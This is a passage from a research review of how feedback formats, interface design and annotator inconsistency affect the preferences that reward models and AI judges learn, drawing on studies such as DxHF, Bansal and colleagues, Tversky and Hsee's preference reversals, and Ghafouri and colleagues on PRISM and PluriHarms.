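The researchers didn't train a system on the answers, so the study doesn't show that demanding questions produce worse ones. Each person answered only five questions of each type, too few to show how quality changes after an hour of work. An explanation may also contain enough information to justify the effort of giving it.

### Making the binary choice easier

A developer can help people make binary choices more accurately instead of asking them for richer feedback. Two long replies are hard to compare because the reader has to remember what each one contained and find the corresponding points. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that does some of this work for the reader and still asks for a binary choice.

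GPT-4 first splits every sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, "he has written and directed two short films" would become one claim about writing and another about directing. A second model scores how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the interface prints less relevant claims in lighter grey. The interface also draws lines between similar claims in the two replies and labels them with a keyword. The full replies remain visible, so people can still read them normally.

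The researchers tested the interface with 160 people, who each made five comparisons with it and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. The conversations came from a public dataset collected by Anthropic, and participants chose the reply they thought was more helpful. Their choices matched the preference recorded in the dataset 61.6% of the time with the ordinary display and 66.3% with the new one (p = 0.029), but choices with the new display took 18 seconds longer on average.

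The new display raised accuracy by less than five percentage points, but this roughly doubled the information in each answer. Accuracy without it was 61.6%, not far above the 50% people would get by guessing. If both replies are equally likely to be the better one, an answer contains about 0.04 bits at 61.6% accuracy and about 0.08 bits at 66.3%. By that measure, the new display saves time whenever an ordinary choice takes more than 18 seconds. Ordinary choices probably did take longer than that, since participants needed about half an hour for two tutorials and ten comparisons.

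This estimate is sensitive to the size of the gain, which is uncertain. If the true improvement were only 2 percentage points, an ordinary choice would have to take almost 50 seconds for the new display to be worthwhile. The calculation also treats the recorded preferences as correct, but they are people's judgements and contain mistakes, so a participant who disagreed with them may have had good reasons.

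People who were less certain of their answers seemed to benefit more. Among participants who gave less than the highest confidence rating, Shi and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points (p = 0.006). Developers could perhaps save time by offering the claims only for difficult pairs. The interface already allows this, because annotators open the claims with a button. Some participants said they would use the claims for complex questions and the ordinary display for simple ones.

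Simulated annotators also benefited most when they were unreliable, but that may be due to how the researchers calculated their choices. A language model scored either the whole reply or each claim, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned the scores into a choice. The formula as printed adds up the claims' scores. If two whole replies score 0.7 and 0.6, the gap is 0.1, and a simulated annotator with β = 1 picks the better one 52% of the time. If each reply instead has ten claims, each with the same score as the whole reply, the gap is 1 and the annotator picks the better reply 73% of the time, although the claims contain no new information.

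In another study, 36 people compared the full interface with versions that lacked either the links or the grey text. They rated the full version most useful, but were only slightly more accurate with it (66.7%) than without the links (65.7%) or the grey text (about 63%). Most of the benefit may come from splitting up the text and showing people where to look.

That guidance could also cause mistakes, because annotators may overlook an important claim that the AI wrongly treats as unimportant. Individual claims also don't show how well a reply reads as a whole, and Shi and colleagues say the interface is not suited to judging tone, style or coherence. Their test excluded questions that required specialist knowledge, so it doesn't show whether the display would help experts judge difficult technical answers.

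Developers could add a slider or a relevance checkbox to a clearer display. Once someone has read two long replies and found where they differ, saying how much better one is may take only a few more seconds. Shi and colleagues tested only binary choices, so it is unclear whether a clearer display would also make slider answers more accurate.

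## Do ratings and choices record the same preferences?

Combining feedback formats, or comparing how quickly a model learns from each, only makes sense if people express the same preferences in all of them, and often they don't. Since at least 1971, psychologists have found that people may choose one option but put a higher price on the other. In one well-known study of chatbot replies, ratings and choices disagreed on about 60% of pairs, although much of that disagreement came from ties and ordinary differences between people.

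### The same replies, rated and compared

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five replies to each of about 5,200 instructions. Some annotators saw one reply at a time and rated it from 1 to 7. Others saw two replies and either picked the better one or called them equal, which is a soft choice. The researchers asked both groups to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgement.

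The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences by counting the higher-rated reply as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. For 500 pairs, they compared these results with the choices of a separate group of crowdworkers, combining three people's answers in each format. They did the same for 42,000 pairs with GPT-3.5 as the annotator. The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of pairs with people and 58% with GPT-3.5. The rate was only slightly lower, at 50%, in a smaller test with GPT-4.

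Grouping the results by type of disagreement makes the 60% look less dramatic:

| Result for the pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in the choices only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

About three quarters of the disagreements between human ratings and human choices involve a tie in one format and a winner in the other. These needn't be contradictions, since someone can give two replies the same score and still prefer one. Ties are also common because all the replies came from the same model, and about 80% of them scored above 4, so most of the scores fell on three steps of the scale.

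For the choice format, Bansal and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to pick one of two replies, with no option to call them equal. They asked for each choice twice, with the replies in opposite order, and recorded a tie if the answer changed. Nearly half of the choices were ties of this kind, which show that GPT-3.5's answer depended on the order but not that it considered the replies equally good.

More worryingly, when both formats produced a winner, the human annotators' ratings and choices favoured the same reply only 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

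But one group of people rated the replies and another compared them, and people disagree with one another even when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured this disagreement by comparing one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scored the same way, human ratings and choices agree 63.1% of the time, so by this measure switching formats made no more difference than switching annotators.

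The comparison isn't quite fair, because the combined answers of three people should be steadier than one person's. If the formats recorded the same preferences, two groups of three should agree more often than one person agrees with a group. So format may have a real effect, but a much smaller one than the 60% figure suggests.

### What might cause the difference

Bansal and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to different qualities when they rate answers than when they compare them. According to their summary, annotators rate denser answers higher but favour accuracy when they compare two. The example they discuss in the main text shows the opposite pattern. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people while following a long list of rules. One reply was short and broke some of the rules, and the other was a rambling story that broke nearly all of them. Two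 of the three people who compared the replies preferred the story, and one of them called the short reply "kind of boring in comparison". The raters went through the rules and gave the short reply a 4 and the story a 2.

A few examples like this can't establish which qualities count for more in which format. The researchers also checked for an effect of length and found none: the replies people preferred and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. The formats disagreed more on close calls, a pattern that ordinary noise would also produce. The two replies' ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when ratings and choices picked the same winner, and by 1.28 points when they picked opposite winners.

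In a further test, annotators rated both replies from 1 to 7 while looking at them side by side. The resulting preferences differed from those based on separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons, almost as often as choices had. This suggests that seeing the replies together may matter as much as whether people rate or choose. Without a second round of separate ratings, though, it is again impossible to tell how much of the 58% is noise.

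### Training on one format and judging in the other

The disagreement between ratings and choices carries over into systems trained on them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. Alpaca-7B generated 64 replies to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the reply it scored highest. People then compared each selected reply with one from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

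When people judged by choosing, replies picked by the reward model trained on choices won 45.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the model trained on ratings and 33.9% for a randomly picked Alpaca reply. When people judged by rating, training on ratings improved the win rate slightly more than training on choices did (5 points against 4.3), but with 553 instructions that difference is far too small to support a conclusion.

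The pattern is clearer when GPT-3.5 is the judge. These are the win rates for a second set of reward models, built on a smaller language model:

| Training data | Win rate when judged by ratings | Win rate when judged by choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 47.7% | 43.9% |
| Ratings converted into choices | 46% | 45% |
| Choices | 42.0% | 47.3% |

The middle row shows that the training formula isn't the only cause, because training on converted ratings with the formula for choices still did better than training on real choices when the judge used ratings. However, GPT-3.5 also supplied the training data, so the reward models may have learned its habits in each format. The human results are better evidence about people, and they show a clear advantage only for training on choices when the judge also used choices.

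These results are about 2023 models, and many of the replies were near-identical ones from a weak assistant. The reason to expect something similar elsewhere comes from psychology.

### Why a choice can weigh qualities differently

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared choosing with a task called matching in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). One of their problems concerned road safety in Israel, where about 600 people died in traffic accidents each year. Participants considered two programmes:

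| | Expected deaths per year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

When people chose between two programmes, X and Y, 67% picked X, which saves more lives and costs $55 million. In the matching task, people saw the same information without the cost of X and filled in the amount that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $30 million implied that X wasn't worth $55 million and that she would choose Y. Only 4% gave amounts that implied a preference for X.

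Programme X saves 70 more lives than Y for an extra $43 million, or roughly $600,000 per life. People have to think about that rate of exchange when matching, but when choosing they can decide that lives matter more than money and pick the programme that saves more. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the most important attribute weighs more in choice than in matching, a pattern psychologists call the prominence effect.

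Nobody trains chatbots with matching tasks, so it matters whether the formats used in training give results closer to choice or to matching. Fischer and Hawkins tested several response formats in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (1993). When people judged how strongly they preferred one option, they favoured the one that was better on the most important attribute, as they did when choosing. When they answered in amounts of money, the results resembled those from matching, and ratings fell between the two.

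People using a comparative slider report how strongly they prefer one option to another, so they probably weigh qualities much as they would in a binary choice. That makes Wilde and colleagues' comparison of sliders with soft choices easier to trust. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators instead named an amount of money for a better reply, which could make people weigh accuracy against style differently than they would when choosing.

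Asking people to name a price has an advantage too. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay* (2026) proposes that the other options on display affect the prices people name less than they affect choices, because people naming a price also consider outside standards, such as what similar goods cost. This advantage may not apply to chatbot replies, which have no familiar price.

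Prominence concerns the kind of answer people give. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the answer the same and changed only what people could see. He asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and to say how much they would pay. Some saw both dictionaries, and others saw only one. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, gives the average offers:

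| | Entries | Condition | Offer when seen alone | Offer when seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 10,000 | Like new | $24 | $19 |
| Dictionary B | 20,000 | Torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but a torn cover is easy to recognize as a flaw. Students who saw only one dictionary therefore judged it mostly by its cover, while those who saw both could tell that B had twice as many entries. The difference in offers when each dictionary was seen alone was not significant (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two conditions was (p < 0.001).

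Hsee concluded that qualities that are hard to judge in isolation count for more when people see the options together. If so, a point of reference should make the reversal disappear. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which 202 students priced CD players. One player held 20 discs, and the other held five but had less distortion. Students who saw only one player offered more for the 20-disc model ($256 against $212), while those who saw both offered more for the one with better sound ($228 against $204). The reversal disappeared among students who also learned the range of distortion among players on the market. They offered more for the better sound whether they saw one player or both.

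A factual error in a chatbot's reply, like the number of entries, is often hard to judge without a comparison. Someone who reads only one reply may not notice that it omits an important side effect of a drug, but she will notice clumsy writing. If a second reply mentions the side effect, the omission becomes obvious. Both theories therefore predict that accuracy will count for more in choices than in ratings, at least for people who consider it the most important quality and find it hard to judge from a single reply. This prediction fits Bansal and colleagues' summary of their results better than it fits their example.

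### When the judge is an AI

Developers now often use language models as judges, and these don't follow the psychologists' pattern neatly. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether style distracts AI judges from what they are supposed to assess. They had four open models from Meta and Alibaba score single replies from 1 to 7 or compare two replies, with ties allowed.

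In one test, researchers took replies that a judge model had rejected and had another model rewrite them to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing the facts. The judge preferred the rewritten reply in about 35% of cases when it compared the two replies directly, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. Larger judges were not consistently less susceptible to these changes than smaller ones.

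A judge that gave every reply a 5 would also pass this test. Tripathi and colleagues therefore used instructions that a program could check, such as "reply in exactly three paragraphs". When one reply followed the instructions and the other broke some of them, scores and comparisons both usually identified the better reply. When the worse reply sounded more confident, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it had broken only one or two instructions, but scores stayed about as accurate.

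They also tested the judges on pairs of replies that followed every instruction equally well. When the judges scored each reply separately, the two scores were identical in 85–93% of cases, depending on the judge. When they compared the replies directly, they called a tie only 2–7% of the time, although the instructions gave them no reason to prefer either one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports something similar for two small OpenAI models. The scores for two replies differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet both models still picked winners when comparing replies, and often picked a different one when asked again.

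A confident tone is easy to notice in a single reply, so Hsee's theory would not predict that it matters more in comparisons. AI judges may look for any difference between the two replies and treat it as a reason to prefer one. Scoring one reply against a list of instructions may also keep the judge focused on those instructions. Either way, results about people and results about AI judges are not interchangeable. Shah and colleagues found that people usually made fewer errors when comparing than when scoring.

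Researchers don't agree that scoring is better for AI judges in general. *SCAN* (2025), which introduces a method for evaluating language models, cites earlier studies for the view that comparisons are typically more reliable. It avoids comparisons because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Tripathi and colleagues studied instruction following, where a checklist exists, but scores might not reflect a subtle difference between two good essays.

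How much ratings and choices disagree can also be a poor guide to how much harm the disagreement does. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents AI judges that prefer the lower-scored of two replies when comparing them directly, and finds that most circular or contradictory comparison results involve ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs responsible for most of the inconsistency are often those that matter least for ranking models correctly. If two replies are nearly equal, it matters little which one wins, unless a bias always favors the same kind of reply. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive without improving their content, models near the bottom of the table climbed well up the ranking based on comparisons.

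### What goes wrong when a developer pools the answers

Most methods for combining feedback formats assume that all answers reflect the same reward function and that only the noise differs between formats. If people weigh qualities differently in each format, that assumption is wrong, and more data won't fix the problem.

Suppose a person's weights for accuracy and brevity add up to 1. When she chooses, she acts as if accuracy has a weight of 0.7, and when she rates, as if it has a weight of 0.4. Reply P is 1 point more accurate than reply Q, and Q is 1 point briefer. The reward gap in favour of P is then

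choices: 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4

ratings: 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2

She prefers P in one format and Q in the other. As she answers more questions, the estimate from her choices converges on 0.7 and the estimate from her ratings on 0.4. If the difference were only noise, the two estimates would move closer together.

If the system pools equal amounts of evidence from ratings and choices, it learns a weight of about 0.55 and prefers P by 0.1, which matches neither set of answers. If more than two thirds of the evidence comes from ratings, the learned weight falls below 0.5 and the system prefers Q. The learned preference therefore depends on how the developer divided the budget between the two. A company that added a star rating to its app could conclude that its users had started to care more about brevity, when only the questions had changed.

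Estimating a separate noise level for each format doesn't solve this. If a system has many choices and few ratings, the ratings will fit badly, so they will be assigned a high noise level and largely ignored. The same will happen to the choices if there are many ratings and few choices. Ghosal and colleagues encountered the same limit with their over-optimistic simulated users.

Mixtures of formats often did well in the simulations by Baur and colleagues and by Fageot and colleagues, but those simulations couldn't reveal this problem because their simulated users had the same preferences in every format. Wang and colleagues' best reward model learned from real ratings and real preferences, but the same people gave both within minutes of each other, which probably kept the two consistent. A developer who merges star ratings from customers with choices from hired annotators can't count on that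 consistency. Combining a comparative slider with binary choices is probably less risky, because people see both replies each time and, if Fischer and Hawkins are right, weigh them similarly.

### Which answers should a developer trust?

One answer is to collect feedback in the format that most resembles how people will use the product. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) points out that people often compare options when they choose but then live with only one of them. Someone who compares two televisions in a shop will have only one at home. Most chatbot users likewise see a single reply, so a difference that is visible only side by side may never affect them. On this view, developers should collect ratings for an ordinary assistant, and choices for a tool that shows several drafts or images to pick from.

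But people can benefit from qualities they don't notice. The dictionary with 20,000 entries is more useful to a music student even if she never learns that another had 10,000. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) discusses a starker case, collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to value a set of ten good baseball cards more highly than a similar set with three mediocre cards added, unless they see both sets. The side-by-side judgement is clearly better here, because the extra cards take nothing away. Comparisons are also more trustworthy when one reply omits a drug warning, even though the patient will read only one reply.

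But comparison doesn't always correct a mistake. In a study that Hsee and colleagues review, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements side by side, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Someone who takes the extra $100 may be correcting a mistake or may be overlooking how much the unfairness will bother her, and we can't tell which from the data.

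Another approach is to trust whichever format gives more consistent answers. An answer that changes when only the tone or the order changes can't be a good guide to quality, and a developer can measure consistency without settling what people really want. This approach favours scores for AI judges checking instructions. It favours choices for people judging a robot whose performance keeps improving, because Hindemith and colleagues' participants changed their standards for star ratings during the session. But consistency is only a minimum requirement, since the students who saw one dictionary could have repeated their offers perfectly and still ignored the number of entries.

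The remaining option is to collect both formats and model the disagreement. The system could learn one set of underlying weights plus a shift for each format. In the example, it would learn that this person's weight for accuracy is 0.3 higher in choices than in ratings. The developer could then see which qualities get different weights in the two formats and decide how to handle them, whereas a pooled model averages the weights and hides the difference.

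However, the developer can't make that decision by fitting the model, because an underlying weight of 0.7 with ratings shifted down by 0.3 fits the answers exactly as well as an underlying weight of 0.4 with choices shifted up by 0.3. To tell these apart, the developer needs other evidence, such as which replies people are still satisfied with after acting on them.

Before building such a model, a developer would also have to check that the disagreement isn't just noise. The same people would have to judge the same pairs in both formats, then repeat each format a few days later. If their choices match their earlier choices 68% of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and their ratings are equally repeatable, then noise alone would produce 68% agreement between ratings and choices. Only lower agreement would suggest that the format itself changes people's judgments. Bansal and colleagues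 used separate groups of people for their two formats, so their data can't be used for this test.

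## Can the design of the interface change the answers?

Even when the format stays the same, people may pick a different option because a developer rewords the question, trains them beforehand or has the replies read aloud. In one series of experiments, people learned to follow a rule for judging a vehicle's route even though they often disagreed with it. In another, a group that heard pairs of chatbot replies and a group that read them favoured the same reply in only 53 of 100 cases. Developers can use such effects to collect answers that a system learns from more easily, but they may then record preferences that people don't hold.

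### Three reasons why an answer may change

Suppose a person scores chatbot replies from 0 to 100 and would give one reply an average of 60 if she judged it many times.

Her answers may contain random error. She answers 52, then 66, then 62, for an average of 60. Averaging more answers reduces the effect of the error.

The interface may also shift her answers in a consistent direction. If replies seem friendlier when a voice reads them aloud, she may add 7 points each time and give 59, 73 and 69. More answers would then only give a more exact estimate of 67, which is 7 points too high. If the system learns from the gaps between replies' scores, a shift that adds 7 points to every reply cancels out, but one that favours long replies, or whichever reply comes second, does not.

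An annotator may also have no opinion until someone asks for one, which psychologists call a constructed preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible example, an annotator who scored an identical reply 87 and later 54. The reply was a neutral answer to the question "Is Kanye a good role model?", which a reader could consider either balanced or evasive. The average of the two scores would mainly show how often each of those judgments came to mind. Wilson and Schooler's jam study raised a similar concern about people who look for reasons for their preferences.

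A developer can detect random error by asking the same question twice on the same screen. They can detect a consistent shift by randomly splitting the annotators between two different screens. Constructed preferences are harder to recognise because they can look stable while the screen stays the same, then change when someone alters a detail that shouldn't matter.

### Two rules for judging a clip

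Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people choose in the way a learning system assumes they do. Such a system has to assume some rule by which people turn their reward function into a choice, and it misinterprets their choices if they use another rule. Most researchers instead look for a better description of how people choose. The figures here come from the paper's April 2026 version.

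Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers since, assumed that people add up the reward in each clip and prefer the higher total. An alternative is that people judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

shortfall = best possible score from the start − (reward in the clip + best possible reward afterwards)

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this the clip's regret. It is called shortfall here because regret already has another meaning in preference learning.

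Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin it collects, and gains 50 when it reaches its destination, which is six moves away. In clip A, it spends three moves driving the wrong way to collect two coins. In clip B, it drives three moves straight towards the destination.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −1 | −3 |
| Best possible reward afterwards | 41 | 47 |
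| Best possible final score | 40 | 44 |
| Shortfall | 4 | 0 |

Someone who compares total reward prefers A by 2 points, and someone who compares shortfalls prefers B by 4. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, the first person picks A 88% of the time and the second picks B 98% of the time, even though both value coins, moves and arrival the same way.

Suppose a person picks B because it is the better route, even though its total reward is −3 and the alternative's is −1. A system that assumes people choose by total reward may wrongly infer that she dislikes coins, or that the road near the destination is valuable in itself. More answers of this kind would only reinforce the error.

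The two rules differ because a clip stops before the task is over. They are largely the same for a language model that writes a single reply, because the reply is the whole task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the difference to matter more when developers train language models on longer series of decisions.

### Showing, training and rewording

The participants first learned how many points everything in the van's world was worth and practised driving, then compared pairs of short clips. Because the researchers had assigned the reward function, they could check every answer against both rules. They tested three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other, and randomly assigned people to an altered interface or a plain one.

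The most direct attempt to influence people's answers was to show a number next to each clip. One group saw the clip's score, and another saw its shortfall, labelled "opportunity cost". Nobody told either group to use these numbers. Developers couldn't do this in practice, because it requires knowing the reward function they are trying to learn, but it tests whether the interface can change people's answers at all.

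In the training experiment, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, saw a worked example and practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12. The researchers then told them to apply the rule to 50 new pairs. In a follow-up experiment, people learned the rule in the van game but gave their answers in a different game, where the goal was to get a spaceship to Earth and most of the point values were different.

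The third intervention changed only the question. In the plain interface, the question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers replaced it with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to consider total reward, and with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to consider shortfall.

The percentages below are the share of answers that match what the rule would give if people applied it without error.

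| Change to the interface | Target rule | People (changed / plain) | Match, plain | Match, changed | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Total reward | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Showing the number | Shortfall | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Training | Total reward | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| Training | Shortfall | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes (p = 0.003) |
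| Training, then a new game | Total reward | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes (p = 0.049) |
| Training, then a new game | Shortfall | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No (p = 0.94) |
| New question | Total reward | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| New question | Shortfall | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No (p = 0.71) |

Showing the number and training on the same game both had clear effects, but training in shortfall did not carry over to the spaceship game. The researchers suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second game. Those trained in shortfall found it harder to stay focused than those trained in total reward (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale). There was also less room for improvement, because people with the plain interface already followed the shortfall rule fairly closely.

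Changing the wording did less than training, but ten percentage points is a large change in the match for one sentence. The effect of wording was also hard to predict. In a further experiment with ten people per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would take into account where the van ended up. The question didn't significantly move answers towards that rule, but it did move them towards judging the quality of the decision (p < 0.01). The researchers had written a different question for that purpose, and it had no significant effect.

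These results are less certain than the p-values indicate. The tests treat hundreds of answers as independent observations, but in most of the experiments the answers came from only nine or ten people per group, so a few unusual people could account for a difference. Many participants also failed the attention and comprehension checks, and the researchers replaced 19 of the 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the first wording experiment. Annotators who are equally careless may respond to a new question differently from the participants who passed, or may not notice it.

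Another problem with the first experiment is that the mix of pairs differed between interfaces. Pairs with a clip in which the van reached an end point, such as its destination, may have been easier to judge. They made up about 21% of the pairs from the plain interface, compared with 46% and 41% from the two altered ones. Part of the large increase in matching answers could therefore be due to easier pairs rather than the interface changes.

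### Better data or bent answers?

The case for influencing people is that the system learned more from their answers. In most of the experiments, the learned reward function produced near-optimal driving more often when people had used the altered interface. This was true even for shortfall training followed by the new game, where the training hadn't measurably changed people's answers.

Training in total reward was the exception, because people followed the rule much more closely but the system learned poorly from their answers. In 428 of the 500 pairs, both clips lasted three moves. If every move earned 2 points more, both clips in such a pair would gain 6 points and the comparison would come out the same, so the answers fit a reward of 1 point per move as well as a cost of 1 point. If the system learns that moves earn points, the best plan is to drive around forever. Learning improved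 when the researchers added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which one van reached its destination early. Making people's answers fit the system's assumptions is therefore not enough if the questions leave out information needed to learn the reward.

Each set of answers fitted its own target rule best. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue from this that the altered interfaces did not simply teach people the point values better, since that would have made the answers fit both rules better.

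The more serious objection is that people may report something other than what they prefer. After training, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 for shortfall and 4.2 for total reward. People matched the two rules about equally often, so they were willing to apply a rule they doubted. By then the interface was asking for a calculation instead of a preference, since the group trained in total reward had to say "which path has the highest score so far".

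Training also made people less likely to answer "can't tell". Of 500 answers in each group, 27 were "can't tell" with the plain interface, compared with 9 after training in shortfall and 3 after training in total reward. Some people may have understood the clips better, while others may have had no preference and used the rule to produce an answer.

Changing the answers doesn't necessarily make the data worse. A system can still learn what a coin is worth from an accurate report of total reward, even if the person would have chosen the other path, as long as it treats the answer as a report of total reward and not as a judgment of which path is better.

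The rule could leave out something people care about. Suppose a passenger compares two clips of a self-driving car, and one of them frightens her. If she has been trained to judge only how efficiently the car approaches its destination, she may pick the frightening clip, and the system won't learn that it scared her. This couldn't happen in the experiments, because the researchers had assigned a complete list of what counted. They describe their interventions as changing how people express a reward function without changing the function itself. That is easy to arrange when the function is assigned, but the experiments can't show that it holds for people's own values.

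Developers could also adapt the system to the people. In the training and wording experiments with the van and the spaceship, 69–73% of answers given with the plain interface matched shortfall, and only 54–60% matched total reward. A system that assumes people judge by shortfall would fit these participants better without training them. It needs more computation because it has to keep estimating the best possible future as its reward function changes, but this seems better than teaching annotators a rule they only partly agree with. Influencing people is easier to justify when they accept the rule on reflection and only need help applying it.

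### When annotators contradict themselves

The van experiments show that designers can change answers deliberately. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unintended changes in answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

A program found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The researchers also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the overall 20% unless a few people supplied most of the consistent pairs, so the 56% figure may overstate how inconsistent annotators generally are.

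In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. The researchers sorted these by their likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | 36.5 points |
| Opinion constructed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 points |
| Misreading or confusion about the task | 4 | 31.0 points |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | 22.0 points |

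The clearest example of "no real opinion" was someone who rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, since people are unlikely to have a deeply held view of that greeting. But the scores may have changed because the person was comparing the greeting with different replies. PRISM showed people up to four replies to the same opening message, so the greeting may have looked poor beside a warmer one and perfect beside a broken one. The categories depend largely on whether the researchers thought a reply could support a real opinion, and the scores alone can't confirm that.

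PluriHarms contains no identical prompts, so the researchers tested sensitivity to wording with three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 70.8% of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone without technical knowledge might take the second request for ordinary engineering, so the difference could reflect a misunderstanding rather than a change of values. With only three pairs, the 16.7% also depends heavily on which prompts the researchers picked.

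### What happens when developers drop inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping highly inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random error, removing these annotators would have made the average rating more precise without moving it much in either direction.

For example, suppose two of five annotators call a prompt harmful and three call it harmless. If the developer removes two of those three for being inconsistent, the majority verdict changes from harmless (3 to 2) to harmful (2 to 1).

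The paper's summary also reports that filtering shifted mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Its results section instead gives 13.19 points as the gap between two groups of annotators, with the more consistent half rating prompts as more harmful than the less consistent half did (p < 0.001). If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points. That is still a large change for a step that many developers would regard as routine cleaning.

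Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. The scale may explain part of this pattern. A strict rater who rates everything between 90 and 100 can never change a rating by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can move that far in either direction. Strict raters would then seem more consistent even if they had thought no harder. A developer who filters by consistency could therefore be selecting for strictness rather than quality.

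The researchers also found no easy way to screen out inconsistent people in advance, since demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures explained almost none of the differences between annotators. Nor did they establish whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would produce a better reward model. The 18.6% shows that this decision matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are closer to what people think.

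### Reading a reply or hearing it

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) kept the wording of the options the same and changed how people received them. The study used 100 pairs of replies from PRISM. One group of online workers read the replies, and another heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Both groups received the replies one after the other, in varied order. Participants rated each reply on a slider without seeing the number, then picked a winner or declared a tie. After exclusions, 94 people remained, and each reply had about nine ratings in each group.

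The researchers averaged the ratings for each reply to see which reply in each pair scored higher. Readers and listeners favored the same reply in 53 of the 100 pairs, about as many as would be expected by chance.

Random error would also cause some disagreement, since nine people are a small panel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the study reports that the averages had a reliability of 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. If the gaps between paired replies were equally reliable and the medium made no difference, two such panels would agree on the winner about 78% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the reliability scores also include differences between prompts, which don't help anyone choose between two replies to the same prompt. But it would have to be much lower to explain 53% agreement.

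A developer can't correct for this by subtracting a constant, because listening changed people's preferences by different amounts and in different directions from prompt to prompt (p < 0.001). On average, it did not favour either reply. The winner changed in 68% of the pairs that made sense only with the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of those that were clear on their own. All participants read that earlier conversation as text, so listeners had to connect what they had read with what they heard.

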